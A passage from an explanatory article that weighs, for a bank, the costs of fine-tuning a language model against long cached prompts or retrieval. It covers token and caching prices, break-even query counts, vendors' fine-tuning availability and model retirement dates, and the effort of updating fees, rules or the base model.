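With F at $500 and a price of $1 per million tokens, c is 9,500 × $0.000001, or $0.0095, and N is about 52,600. But providers charge much less for cached input, which is text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed and stored. If cached text costs a tenth of the usual price, N rises to about 526,000.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for late November 2026 makes the discount even larger for two of its four models:

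| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Queries to recover $500, uncached | Queries to recover $500, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 5,300 | 52,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 26,300 | 526,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 52,600 | 1.05 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | 526,000 | 5.3 million |

Storing text in the cache for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. If the bank files 5,000 messages a day with Terra and stores the long text again every half hour, the 9,500 tokens cost about $2.95 a day, compared with $47.50 without caching. The bank would then recover its $500 in about 170 days, rather than 11 days without caching.

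The table still makes training look cheaper than it is, because it assumes that OpenAI sells a trained version of each model at the same price per token. OpenAI's fine-tuning price list contains only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. A trained GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, or $0.00043 for a 500-token message and a ten-token answer. Luna costs $0.00015 with the whole 10,000-token prompt, if 9,500 of those tokens are cached and it answers without reasoning first. At these prices, training doesn't save money at any number of messages, but it could still be worthwhile if the trained model files messages more accurately.

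Computing accounts for very little of the $500. At GPT-4.1 mini's training price of $5 per million tokens, three passes over 2,400 short messages cost about $1.35. In the 24-paper study, an hour on one processor was enough for LoRA, and a search for better questions cost $1.66. The rest of the $500 pays people to collect and check labels and test the result. The bank has to spend much of that on a long prompt too.

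Caching doesn't help with nearest-example prompting because the examples change with every message. But 20 nearest examples take only about 750 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, they cost $0.00075 per query, so it would take about 667,000 queries to recover $500 spent on training.

A bank that runs an open model on its own computers pays for the hardware, and training can let it use a smaller model. Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, using a system that answers questions about the manual for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. They trained Llama models on 3,614 checked question-and-answer pairs with retrieved passages in the context. The trained 3-billion-weight model had an F1 of 0.597 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with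 0.595 for the untrained 8-billion-weight model, and needed about 9 gigabytes less memory. Training the larger model raised its score only to 0.617.

### Which models a bank can still train

Few leading commercial models allow fine-tuning in late 2026, and the trained versions usually don't outlive the model underneath.

OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and on January 14, 2027 it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them. An existing customer who fine-tunes one in the first days of January will have it for less than two weeks. OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement, but Luna is not on its list of models that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but the notice date it lists for GPT-4.1 is October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown. Some customers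 may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

By contrast, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on November 20, 2026 that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash was generally available. The notes also mention a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results.

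Google also retires its models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page gives a release date of May 19, 2026 and a retirement date of May 19, 2027 or later. According to Google Cloud's *model versions* page, Google blocks new access, including new training, a month before a model retires, and then withdraws the model. Fine-tuned versions seem to retire at the same time. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a post on Google's developer forum, Cristobal reported that a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same expiry date as the original model.

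In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, as available for fine-tuning on Amazon's Bedrock service. When a model enters its "Legacy" period, AWS restricts further training but lets customers keep using the versions they have. After the end-of-life date, AWS removes the original model from every region, and requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider.

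Microsoft offers more support for some older models. davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's Foundry blog, that current customers could continue to fine-tune both models. Microsoft also keeps fine-tuned versions running after it retires the originals.

A bank that trains an open model such as Qwen3.8-27B can keep it as long as it likes, but has to run it and decide when to repeat the training on a newer model.

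### What a change costs

Updating a transfer fee is the easiest change to make if the fee is in a document, because staff only have to edit one page and a program recomputes the index entries for that page's passages.

Editing a rule in a prompt is almost as quick, but the bank has to test the edit, since one plausible exception in the escalation example made the results worse. Running all 300 check disputes through Terra costs about 30 cents for input if each takes 1,000 tokens. Most of the cost of testing is the labour of labelling the disputes, which the bank pays for once.

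Changing something in the weights takes much longer. To add a new fee, the bank has to repeat the whole routine for training facts in, from writing varied texts to testing the result. With SIEVE, changing one discount requires new questions and answers wherever that discount applies. Training itself can be short. Bhushan and colleagues' update took 7 minutes for the manual and 34 for the articles, although they also had to test four values of α to choose one.

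Moving to a new base model reverses some of these differences. The document store carries over unchanged, and so does its index unless the embedding model changes. Written rules carry over as text, though the bank has to retest them. A trained update usually doesn't carry over, because LoRA's matrices are a correction to one particular set of weights, and a different model has different weights, usually in matrices of a different size. Bhushan and colleagues could move theirs because the base and instruction-following versions share a design and most of what they learned. The bank can reuse only its labelled messages and has to train again.

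It therefore has to recover the cost of each round of training before the base model is retired. If that model lasts a year, the bank needs to handle about 144 messages a day without caching, or about 2,900 with it, to recover $500 of training and upkeep at Terra's price.
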